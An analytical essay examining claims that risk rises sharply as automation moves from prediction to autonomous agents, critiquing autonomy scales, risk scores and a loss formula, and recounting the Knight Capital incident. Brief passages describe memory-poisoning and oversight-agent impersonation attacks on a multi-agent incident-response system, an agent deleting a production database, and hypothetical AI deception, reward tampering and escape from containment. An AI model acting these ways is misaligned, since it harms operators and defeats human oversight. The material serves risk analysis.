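# How risk changes as automation moves from prediction to autonomous action

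## The claim and the stages it compares

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that a person would otherwise do. For a long time, automating office and computer work meant writing rules, such as "if an invoice exceeds a limit, send it to a manager." Machine learning replaced some of those rules with statistical models that predict, for example, whether a borrower will default or whether a payment is fraudulent. Since the early 2020s, large language models, which generate text and code from a written request, have taken over a good deal of drafting. The newest systems are agents, which are AI systems that plan several steps towards a goal and carry them out through tools such as a database, a web browser or a command line.

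Many people suspect that each of these changes brought more danger than the last. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) draws this suspicion as a curve. The paper comes from Data61, a research unit of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and the University of New South Wales. Most of it describes the "4C Framework" for securing systems of many agents, named after its four layers (Core, Connection, Cognition, Compliance). The claim about risk comes before the framework and takes up one figure and a few sentences.

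They define marginal risk as "the additional risk incurred when moving from one stage of automation to the next", and write that it "can rise sharply" as systems move from passive prediction to autonomous action and to coordination between agents. The definition gives only four marginal risks for the five stages, because the first stage has no predecessor. They do not name an outside baseline for the first stage, but it would presumably be people doing the work by hand.

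### The five stages

| Stage | How the system produces its output | What the system does | Risks the authors name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule-based automation | Hand-written rules | Executes a fixed workflow | Brittleness, misconfiguration, badly handled edge cases |
| 2. Classic machine learning | A statistical model fitted to labelled data | Classifies, ranks or scores | Bias, dataset shift |
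| 3. Deep learning | A multilayer neural network that finds its own patterns in data | Predicts | Opaque decisions, failures that are hard to audit |
| 4. Generative AI | A large language model or similar network that produces new content | Drafts and suggests, while a person decides | Hallucinations, errors in high-stakes settings, persuasive misuse |
| 5. Agents, single and multiple | A language model that plans and calls tools | Carries out actions | Cascading failures, misaligned actions, emergent group behaviour |

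Dataset shift means that the cases a model is used on no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. A hallucination is a fluent statement with no basis in fact. The authors use "emergent group behaviour" to mean outcomes of agents interacting that nobody could trace to any single agent.

The last column lists kinds of failure, and a longer list doesn't necessarily mean more harm. A stage could add three new ways to fail and still hurt fewer people if the new failures are rare or minor. The authors also record what each stage adds but say little about what it removes. For example, the complaint against hand-written rules is that they handle edge cases badly, and a model that learns from data may handle some of the cases the rule-writer forgot. The authors define marginal risk as a net quantity, so it should include those gains, and it could even be negative for some steps.

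They say that failures in classic machine learning usually stayed local, could be interpreted and remained within one domain, whereas with agents, small errors can spread from one system to the next. This is the one thing they say about how failures differ in size, and it is more useful than the list of names.

### The same security incident at three stages

The paper's running example is incident response, the work a company's security team does when somebody may have broken into its computers. In the oldest version, software watches the network and flags anomalies, and an analyst reads the alerts and handles the rest of the response. If the software is wrong, the analyst wastes time on a false alarm or never hears about a real intrusion.

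At the fourth stage, a language model drafts a summary of the incident or suggests a query to run on the logs (records of computer activity). The model can now be wrong in more ways, since its summary can include an invented cause as well as omit a real one. But a person still runs the commands and applies the fix.

At the fifth stage the system opens the ticket, queries the logs and triggers the remediation itself. Abuadbba and colleagues split the work among four agents. One triages alerts and opens the incident record, and another collects logs and details of the affected machines. A remediation agent then proposes or executes a step from a runbook, a written procedure approved in advance. An oversight agent enforces approvals before any high-impact step.

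The paper describes several ways this arrangement can fail. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory might insert the entry "host A is already isolated", causing the system to keep suppressing valid warnings about that machine even though the model and tools haven't changed. One agent's mistaken reading of a log can pass from agent to agent until it looks like a consensus. Someone who impersonates the oversight agent controls the last check before the fix runs. Some of these failures have counterparts at the earlier stages, since a poisoned log would mislead an analyst too. At the fifth stage, however, the mistaken belief can lead straight to an action, such as cutting the wrong server off the network, without anyone reading a draft first.

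The example makes the claim plausible and shows a mechanism, but it gives no quantity. The figure is also a drawing with no data behind it. The paper reports no incident counts by stage, failure rates or expert estimates that could be used to plot a curve. It does cite real incidents, including a coding agent that reportedly deleted a production database in July 2025, but they all involve language models, and it offers nothing comparable for the first three stages. The paper describes its framework as conceptual and leaves metrics to future work, so it would be unfair to fault it for the missing numbers, but anyone who cites the figure as a finding is making a mistake.

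### Another meaning of "marginal risk"

"Marginal risk" already had another meaning in AI policy, and the two are easy to confuse. In the debate over open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download), it means the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing technology, such as web search. If a search engine already returns the dangerous instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming on its own.

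Both meanings of marginal risk subtract a baseline risk, but the baselines differ. For Abuadbba and colleagues, the baseline is the previous stage of automation, while in the open-weight debate it is whatever is available in the world today. One system can therefore have two quite different marginal risks. If a company installs the remediation agent, the agent probably adds risk compared with a language model that drafts and an analyst who decides. But if the company has no analyst on duty at three in the morning, and an intruder would otherwise go unchallenged until nine, the agent may well reduce risk. A statement that agents "add risk" is incomplete without a baseline, which for the curve is the previous stage.

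### Two variables on one axis

The stages rank systems by how they work, from rules to learned models to generative models. But the explanation for the rising curve depends on authority to act, meaning what a system may do in the world without a person carrying out or approving the action. This authority does not rise steadily across the stages. In the table's third column, rule-based automation executes, the next two stages predict, the fourth drafts, and agents execute again.

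How advanced a system is doesn't determine whether it acts alone. A ten-line, rule-based script can block an internet address after five failed logins without human review, even if the user only forgot a password. Stock-trading software has long sent orders without a person approving each one, as the American broker Knight Capital's did in 2012. By contrast, when a state-of-the-art language model drafts an incident summary, nothing on the network changes until an analyst acts.

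The middle stages are also hard to separate. Abuadbba and colleagues describe deep-learning systems as essentially passive, able to predict but unable to plan or take actions. That is true of the model itself, but someone can build a system that acts on its predictions. A bank can send a fraud score to an investigator or use it to decline the payment automatically. Driver-assistance systems steer and brake based on the output of neural networks.

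The paper contains part of a possible reply. It says that modern agents, unlike earlier rule-based ones, adapt and can reason and plan in open environments. A script can do only what its author wrote down, while an agent with a command line can do many things nobody wrote down, so the same permission lets the agent do more. This seems right, and it is a good reason to expect risk to depend on the two variables jointly. It is also a reason to keep them separate, because a chart that merges them can't show how they interact.

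Combining several changes in one step matters most between stages four and five, where the paper locates the sharp rise in risk. The system gains authority to act, but it may also go from one model to many agents, and from a closed setting to one that spans several organisations. If harm rose after this step, nobody could tell from the series of stages which change caused it. To find out, one would compare the same model with and without permission to run the fix, or a script and a model with the same permission.

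The paper's own security advice treats authority as something to set separately. The paper recommends strictly separating tools that only read, such as log queries, from tools that act, such as those that isolate a machine or replace its passwords. It also recommends giving each agent credentials for only the actions it needs. An operator who follows this advice can run a fifth-stage system with something close to fourth-stage authority.

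### Scales that track authority alone

Engineers had been ranking machines by authority for decades before language models existed. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. It has ten levels. In the version that later authors usually reprint, they run roughly as follows:

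1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer's own program so determines.
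10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

The levels in the list don't depend on how the computer arrives at its suggestion. The login-blocking script is at level 7 or above, while the language model that suggests a query is at about level 4. The boundary between levels 5 and 6 is important because an operator who doesn't respond stops the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

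One number per system is still crude, since a machine may do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In incident response, software that gathers logs and flags anomalies heavily automates the first two functions and leaves the other two to people. The script that blocks addresses does almost no analysis beyond counting to five, but it fully controls selection and execution. The step from advice to action falls between the second and third functions, where the system goes from informing a person's choice to selecting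 or carrying out the action.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks present-day agents by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. To illustrate this, it keeps the model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) the same at all five levels.

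As an *operator*, the user plans the work and asks the agent for a search query or a summary when needed. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a shared plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's tasks at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent does the planning, and may be unable to take control directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it hits a blocker, such as a login screen or a consequential action that needs approval. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

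There are now many scales of this sort. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents several, including a five-level scale adapted from the levels of driving automation and a four-level scale from the OECD. In the OECD's scale, the system recommends, acts only if a human approves, acts unless a human intervenes, or acts with no human involved. This is close to a condensed version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But not every scale separates authority from capability. In one that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, by Morris and colleagues, autonomy rises as capabilities progress, much as it does in the five stages.

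A system's position on any of these scales does not determine how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends on the tools an agent has. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day with nobody watching, so its autonomy is high, but it is hard to see what harm it would do. In the argument of Abuadbba and colleagues, authority to act has to include both the absence of a person and what the system's tools can do.

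The levels can also overstate the difference between two systems. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that earns money on its own and another that needs a user's approval to do so. A safety test run without a user would pass the second agent because it would fail the task. But they argue that the two carry similar risks if the second needs only one simple approval. The protection an approver provides depends on whether they read what is on the screen, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver level.

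## What it would mean for risk to rise nonlinearly

On a graph of risk against stage of automation, the vertical axis could show a measurement, such as the number of harms per 1,000 tasks, but the horizontal axis only lists five stages in order. A curve is convex if it rises by a larger amount at each equal step, so calling this one convex requires deciding which steps are equal. The list of stages from Abuadbba and colleagues gives no way to tell whether the move from hand-written rules to classic machine learning is as large as the move from generative models to agents, or what "as large" would mean here.

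A list like this forms an ordinal scale. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that items on an ordinal scale can be ranked, but their ranks can't be added or subtracted. On an interval scale, such as temperature, differences also have meaning, and on a ratio scale, such as weight, so does "twice as much". *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), a paper on evaluating search systems, uses the example of the European Union's classes of sparkling wine, which are ordered by sugar content. Each class could be numbered by its maximum sugar content or by the square of that figure, and either ranking would be acceptable because the order stays the same. The numbers 1 to 5 for stages of automation also show only order, and human-factors researchers who rank systems by degree of automation have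 cautioned readers about their own ranks.

### Straightening the curve

Suppose someone measured harm at each stage, along with the share of the system's actions that no one reviews, and got the invented figures below. The last column shows the unreviewed share.

| Stage | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Added since the previous stage | Share of actions no one reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/15 |
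| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3/15 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7/15 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 1 |

Harm is convex when plotted against the stage number, since the steps add 1, 2, 4 and 8. The same five figures lie on a straight line if the horizontal axis is the share of actions that go unreviewed. Harms then equal 1 + 15 × the share, so each extra fifteenth of the actions that goes unreviewed adds one harm per 1,000 tasks. If the stages sat at 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 1 on a different scale, the curve would flatten as it rose.

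Placing each stage at a distance proportional to its harm turns any series that rises at every step into a straight line, and this is how the shares in the table came about. A straight line found this way is therefore no more informative than the convex curve. But if somebody measured the shares independently and the line still appeared, that would suggest that every unreviewed action carries about the same risk, and that the last step looks steep only because it removes the reviewer from more than half of all actions at once.

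Claims that risk rises nonlinearly make sense when the axis has a unit. Krisper mentions that people perceive the risk of driving as rising linearly with speed, when it actually rises with the square of speed or even faster. Crash data could disprove this claim, because kilometres per hour are equal steps however dangerous people think they are. The shape of the curve still depends on the unit, since a risk that rises with the square of speed rises linearly with kinetic energy. But speed can be measured, and nobody has an instrument for measuring the distance between deep learning and generative AI.

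Splitting a stage changes how much harm each step adds, but respacing the stages does not. Abuadbba and colleagues put single agents and groups of agents together in stage five. Suppose that single agents cause 12 harms per 1,000 tasks and groups of agents cause 16. With a separate stage for each, the series becomes 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, and the last three steps add 4 each. The sharp rise at the end disappears, although no system has become safer. Marginal risk therefore depends on how finely one divides the history of automation into stages.

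### What to count as risk

The vertical axis needs decisions as well, and several of them can change the shape of the curve or even its direction.

Automation usually increases the number of tasks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which models how failures turn into harm, notes that automated systems may handle more decisions, and that this higher volume may expose more ways to fail. For example, an analyst who handles 50 security alerts a day and causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 would cause one incident every 20 days. An agent that handles 5,000 a day at half that rate would cause 2.5 incidents a day. Harm per alert would halve, but total harm would be fifty times as high. The rate is the better guide to whether the analyst or the agent should handle a given alert, though the company's insurer would want to know the total.

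The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 rises by a larger amount at each step, but always by 100%. In the series 10, 14, 19, 25, 32, the increases grow from 4 to 7 while the percentage increases shrink from 40% to 28%. Someone could correctly describe the second series as either accelerating risk or slowing percentage growth in risk.

Average harm and worst-case harm can also diverge. Krisper borrows an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. An American military hazard matrix would arguably give both leaks the top frequency rating and then rank the ten-pound leak higher because each spill is worse, even though the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. If agents make fewer but larger mistakes than people, average harm could fall at the same step where worst-case harm rises sharply. For a company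 deciding whether to give an agent access to its production database, the worst case probably matters more.

Finally, the figure can be gross, or it can be net of the harm people caused when they did the work. Subtracting the same rate of human error from all five stages would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. But different stages replace different human work, so the net curve can have a different shape from the gross one. Suppose a drafting system causes 4 harms per 1,000 tasks and replaces work in which people caused 3, while an agent causes 8 and replaces work in which people caused 1. From the drafting system to the agent, gross harm rises by 4, but net harm rises by 6, from 1 to 7. If people had caused more harm in the second job than in the first, net harm would have risen by less than gross harm.

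### Claims that data could settle

The weakest useful claim is that risk rises from each stage of automation to the next. Testing it requires the same measure of harm on comparable tasks for each pair of neighbouring stages, but not a measure of how far apart the stages are. A single well-measured fall in risk would refute the claim, and one could plausibly occur between hand-written rules and machine learning.

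A bolder claim is that one particular step, for example from drafting to acting, adds more harms per 1,000 tasks than any other. Respacing the stages doesn't affect this claim, but whoever makes it has to fix the stage boundaries beforehand, or a critic can shrink the step by splitting it. Testing the claim also takes a lot of data, because it compares two differences that are each uncertain. In the invented series, the step from stage three to stage four adds 4 harms per 1,000 tasks, and the step from stage four to stage five adds 8. With 1,000 tasks at each of the three stages, chance alone gives the gap between those steps a standard error of about 7, nearly double the gap. An evaluator would need roughly 13,000 tasks per stage for the gap to reach twice its standard error. This assumes that harms occur independently, which is optimistic for copies of one model that share the same flaws.

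To show that risk rises nonlinearly in the strict sense, one needs at least three data points and a horizontal axis with units. A straight line fits any two points, but a third lets one compare the slopes of two segments. An operator could, for instance, measure risk while running the same agent with people reviewing all of its actions, half of them and none of them. Those three points still couldn't distinguish a steady acceleration from a sudden jump somewhere between half and none, and the two call for different precautions.

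The claim closest to the intuition behind the rising curve is that authority to act adds more risk when the system is more capable. Statisticians call this an interaction. Testing for it takes at least four measurements, because a less capable and a more capable system must each be measured with and without the authority. Suppose that authority raises the number of harms from 1 to 3 with the weaker system and from 2 to 6 with the stronger one. There is an interaction in absolute terms, because authority adds 2 harms in the first case and 4 in the second, but not in proportional terms, because it triples the number of harms in both.

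Authority could also add less risk as capability grows. A more capable model can do more damage with a command line, but it may misread fewer logs, and the second effect could be larger. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and current practice makes it hard to answer. Feng and colleagues observe that evaluations of agents rely mainly on capability benchmarks, and they recommend measuring autonomy separately. Lassiter and Bent agree, and want autonomy evaluations to record how much user involvement an agent requests. Accident records from ordinary use wouldn't answer the question by themselves, because organisations choose which systems to trust with authority.

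*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes regulating access to AI systems by tier, makes a multiplicative version of the claim. Its autonomy scale runs from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards a stricter tier even if its capability alone would not, because autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". If that is literally true, giving a system more authority adds the most harm where a mistake would already be harmful. A 2×2 experiment with harm as the outcome could test this.

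*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports such an experiment on other variables. It crossed three factors, each at a low and a high level: pressure to reach a goal, degradation of the constraints on the agent, and the opportunity to do something unsafe. Five models worked in six domains with five repetitions per condition, for a total of 1,200 runs. Because the factors were crossed, the experiment could estimate how they interact. Greater opportunity to do something unsafe raised the rate of loss of control by 45.7 percentage points more when the constraints were degraded than when they weren't. Neither of these factors is the same as authority or capability, so the figure isn't an estimate of the interaction between those two. But anyone who claims that authority and capability interact could test the claim with the same kind of experiment.

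### Arguments from lists of risks

The published arguments for rising risk mostly list what can go wrong at each level of autonomy. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, write that systems with more autonomy pose "a superset of risks" of those with less, meaning all the old risks and some new ones. Their examples follow a six-level scale. People can misuse even a simple system whose workings they can't observe. A system that learns during operation may also tamper with its reward or follow its instructions literally without doing what was intended. A system that adjusts how it interacts with the world, with help from people or other agents, might deceive somebody into an unauthorised action. At the highest level, a system that can modify or copy itself might escape the isolated environment meant to contain it and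 replicate.

If each level keeps every earlier risk at undiminished probability and severity, total risk can't fall from one level to the next. That condition may fail, because a system that learns could commit an old error less often. Even if it holds, the argument supports a rise but not a convex one. Successive additions of 10, 5 and 1 satisfy the superset claim as well as additions of 1, 5 and 10 do, and they give a curve that flattens out. Gipiškis and colleagues don't supply the sizes of these additions, and they state that they don't claim all the risks in their catalogue are equally likely or severe.

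A smaller problem is that the levels' sets of risks are not strictly nested. Gipiškis and colleagues define level 2 as non-transparent and levels 3 to 6 as transparent, so a risk that arises because the supervisor can't see how a system reaches its outputs should disappear at level 3. They also define the levels by what the system can do and put human supervision on a separate scale, so the superset argument is more about capability than authority to act.

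*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a more detailed argument. It uses five levels, based on how much of a program's flow a model controls. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue with further steps. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The paper examines how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. A risk can be inherent, meaning it comes with the underlying model at every level. Autonomy can also amplify a risk, or have countervailing effects, increasing both risk and benefit.

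Mitchell and colleagues mark autonomy as amplifying the risk for nine of the 14 values, including safety, security and privacy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they mark opposing effects. Efficiency, for example, improves when an agent finishes more tasks unaided but suffers when someone has to untangle a chain of its errors. Half of the 14 values also carry an inherent risk that is present at the lowest level of autonomy. This mixed pattern is more believable than a single rising curve. Combining the values into one curve would require weighing losses such as privacy against gains such as saved time, which Mitchell and colleagues do not attempt.

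Mitchell and colleagues' security argument comes closest to claiming that risk jumps at a particular step. At the first four levels, developers control the code that an agent can run, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and executes its own code may open breaches that developers did not foresee. This is a plausible reason to expect a jump at the last step, but the paper argues for the jump without measuring it. One could test for it by giving the same model a fixed set of tools in one condition and free code execution in another.

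The paper's appendix, which describes every value at every level of autonomy, makes the rise in risk look steeper than the main text does. The main text treats inconsistency as inherent, because language models give varying answers at any level of autonomy. The appendix describes the lowest level as having "completely predictable outputs" and the highest as entirely unpredictable. If systems at the lowest level are already as inconsistent as a language model, inconsistency increases less between the lowest level and the highest.

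Their argument against full autonomy rests more on the worst case than on how risk grows as autonomy increases. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Removing those people would be intolerable even if the system were nearly always right. This is a strong argument about one step in one setting, and it doesn't depend on how risk changes at lower levels of autonomy.

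*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, argues that "autonomy raises failure severity." The main damage from an agent that only advises is wasted time and misleading explanations, whereas the main damage from one that controls the network is unsafe changes and delays in reversing them. The survey says this rule is qualitative and not based on empirical measurement.

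### Scores that build in a shape

Organisations often need a number before the data exist, so they score systems on several factors and combine the scores. This method itself affects the shape of the risk curve. Krisper lists common ways to number five ratings from "very low" to "very high", including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. An assessor who gives the five stages of automation these five ratings gets a straight line from the first numbering and a convex curve from the second, without having learned anything about the stages in between.

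Adding and multiplying scores differ in a similar way. Suppose an assessor scores probability from 1 to 4 and severity from 1 to 3. If the assessor adds the scores, raising probability from 3 to 4 always adds one point. If the assessor multiplies them, the same change adds one point at the lowest severity and three at the highest. Multiplying therefore assumes that probability and severity interact, even if nobody has tested whether they do.

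Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a multiplicative score for AI agents in banks:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Narayanan and Nagaraj score an agent's risk using its impact (1 to 10), its autonomy (1 to 5) and a tool score of up to 20. One extra level of autonomy adds 1.2 points for an agent with an impact of 2, and 6 points for an agent with an impact of 10. The score rises linearly with autonomy if impact is fixed, but impact also rises when a system moves from advice to action. Their guide assigns an impact of 1 to a system that only retrieves information, 5 to one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker, and 10 to one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. The formula therefore counts the absence of a person twice, once in impact and once in autonomy. If impact goes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 as autonomy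 goes from 1 to 5, the first term of the score goes 1.2, 4.8, 10.8, 19.2, 30. This rise is convex purely because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy. Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrate the scheme on a simulated inventory of 17 agents, so they do not test the score's shape against real losses.

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a different rule. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent goes into the top tier if any dimension scores 3, or if it is at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. It goes into the middle tier if its highest score is 2 or its average score is at least 1.5.

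Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to separate the low tier from the middle one, but it can't. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and a single 2 already puts the agent in the middle tier. The highest score does the sorting, along with the autonomy level. Their examples show the effect:

| Type of system | Autonomy level | Sum of twelve scores | Highest score | Tier |
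|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding autocomplete | 1 | 14 | 2 | Middle |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 14 | 2 | Middle |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 17 | 3 | Top |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 15 | 2 | Middle |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 25 | 3 | Top |
| Physical system, such as a driverless car | 5 | 23 | 3 | Top |
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 28 | 3 | Top |

A rule based on the maximum makes risk rise in steps. Once one dimension reaches 3, the other eleven can rise without raising the agent's overall rating, so authority and capability can never compound under this rule. The framework also assigns autonomy levels 1 and 2 to low risk, 3 and 4 to medium risk, and 5 to high risk, so moving from level 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4 does not change the rating.

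Liu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. That's a reasonable policy for deciding which systems need close scrutiny, but the resulting tiers aren't evidence of how risk grows with autonomy. The table ranks decision support, where a person makes the final choice, above an agent that executes payments, because some decision-support systems handle regulated data, which scores 3. The transaction agent gets only 1 for action authority, although the framework's own rubric reserves 3 for "full transaction execution authority". A 3 would put it in the top tier too.

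## How a failure becomes harm, and the attempt to measure it

Risk scores take whatever shape their designers give them. Probabilities and dollar losses are harder to bend, because someone can check them against records. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, which appeared in February 2026, Vishal Srivastava and Tanmay Sah write the expected loss from an automated decision as a product of three such quantities:

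E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

E[Loss] is the average loss per decision over a long run of decisions. F is a failure of the system, such as a wrong credit score, and P(F) is its probability. H is harm, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The vertical bar means "given", so P(H|F,A), the propagation probability, is the probability that a failure turns into harm at automation level A. S is the severity of the harm, and E[S|H] is its average when harm occurs.

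Unlike the five stages of automation, the formula separates how good a system is from what its operator lets it do. A fraud model has the same P(F) whether it declines payments itself or sends scores to an investigator, but more of its mistakes will probably reach customers in the first case. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too much on reducing P(F) and too little on reducing the propagation probability.

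Srivastava and Sah need two assumptions to derive the formula. The first is that harm occurs only when the system's failure leads to an action. This leaves out harm from failures to act, such as when monitoring software misses an intruder who then does damage. The second is that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. They concede that it might, because firms may test a system more carefully before letting it run alone, and because of the higher volume of decisions already mentioned.

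If they also assume that executing a failed output always causes harm, the propagation probability equals the fraction of failed outputs that get executed. An operator can measure this fraction if it also logs the failures that people catch. Some executed failures are harmless, since a mistaken order for ten shares may cost nothing. But comparisons between levels of automation still work if the harmless fraction of executed failures is the same at every level.

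### Putting a number on automation

Srivastava and Sah build A from three components:

- Decision authority is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides.
- The override component runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when people are less able to override the system.
- The detection component also runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when people take longer to notice a failure.

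A is the highest of the three, on the reasoning that one missing safeguard can be enough to let a failure through. This has the same drawback as the maximum rule in the TrustX framework. Once a system decides alone, its A is 1, and a better off-switch can't lower it.

The paper's worked examples don't follow this rule. A "fully automated approval pipeline" for loans gets an A of 0.9, although decision authority alone should make it 1. A pipeline where people review the larger approvals gets 0.1, although human approval should put it at 0.5 or more. The calculations still work, because Srivastava and Sah choose the propagation probabilities directly. But an assessor who applied their definitions to a real system couldn't place it on the same scale as their examples.

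In the loan example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month. The model fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. In the fully automated pipeline, 85% of failures go through:

0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision

With human review, people catch 85% of failures and 15% go through:

0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per decision

The automated pipeline has an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month from 25.5 harmful failures. The reviewed pipeline has an expected loss of $225,000 a month from 4.5 failures. If review costs $100,000 a month, it saves the lender a net $950,000 a month.

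Srivastava and Sah call the example stylised, and the result depends almost entirely on reviewers catching 85% of failures. In the example, people review only approvals above $10,000, so they never see small loans or applicants the model wrongly rejected. It's hard to see how they would catch that many. If they caught half, the expected loss would be $750 per decision and the net saving $425,000 a month. Even catching half depends on reviewers staying alert when the model is nearly always right.

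### The shape of the loss curve

The gradient is the change in expected loss per unit of automation. Since Srivastava and Sah hold P(F) and E[S|H] constant, it is:

dE[Loss]/dA = P(F) × dP(H|F,A)/dA × E[S|H]

In the loan example, P(F) × E[S|H] is $1,500, so the expected loss is $1,500 times the propagation probability at every level of automation. The loss curve is therefore convex if and only if the propagation probability curve is convex.

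Removing reviewers increases the loss by making each failure more likely to cause harm, but that probability can't exceed 1. The automated pipeline already loses $1,275 of the $1,500 it would lose if every failure caused harm. If reviewers let 15% of failures through, removing them can multiply the loss by at most 6.7.

Srivastava and Sah also define an elasticity, the percentage change in expected loss for a 1% change in A:

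elasticity = d log P(H|F,A) / d log A

An elasticity above 1 means that loss rises more than in proportion to automation (A). They expect the elasticity to be higher where nobody can reverse a mistake, as in surgery. In the loan example, A rises ninefold and the loss 5.7-fold, for an average elasticity of about 0.8. In their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, they assume that the propagation probability rises from 0.15 to 0.9 as A goes from 0.3 to 0.9, for an average elasticity of about 1.6.

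The elasticity is only meaningful if A has a true zero and equal units. A has neither, because it is the maximum of three scores, one of which takes only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Squaring every value of A would keep all systems in the same order but halve every elasticity.

The convex curve in the paper is an assumption. Srivastava and Sah look for the cheapest level of automation, where the saving from slightly more automation equals the extra expected loss. To guarantee that this point is a minimum, they assume that the cost curves and the propagation probability are all convex. They leave the form of the propagation probability open, mentioning linear, logistic and threshold curves as possibilities. A logistic curve steepens and then flattens, and a threshold curve stays low until it jumps, so neither is convex throughout. If the curve flattened throughout, the cheapest choice could well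 be one extreme, either full review or none.

Expected loss can rise much faster if all three factors increase. Suppose that a lender gives its model more authority, and P(F), the propagation probability and the average severity all double. The expected loss per decision rises eightfold, from $225 to $1,800. The product can be convex even if none of the factors is. If each factor rises from 1 to 2 to 3, the product rises from 1 to 8 to 27.

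This is probably the best argument for a steep rise in risk, but it depends on the factors rising together. Srivastava and Sah expect at least two of them, severity and propagation, to rise for agents, because failures can compound over several actions before anyone notices. But a better model may fail less often. If P(F) halves while the other two factors double, the loss only doubles, and if P(F) falls to a quarter, the loss doesn't change.

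### Knight Capital

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading software made stock trades that nobody wanted. The American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a detailed account in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for trading venues. In late July, Knight's technicians began installing new code so that customers could use a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. One technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

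Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept sending child orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, and lost over $460 million on them.

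Staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring tool didn't display it. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

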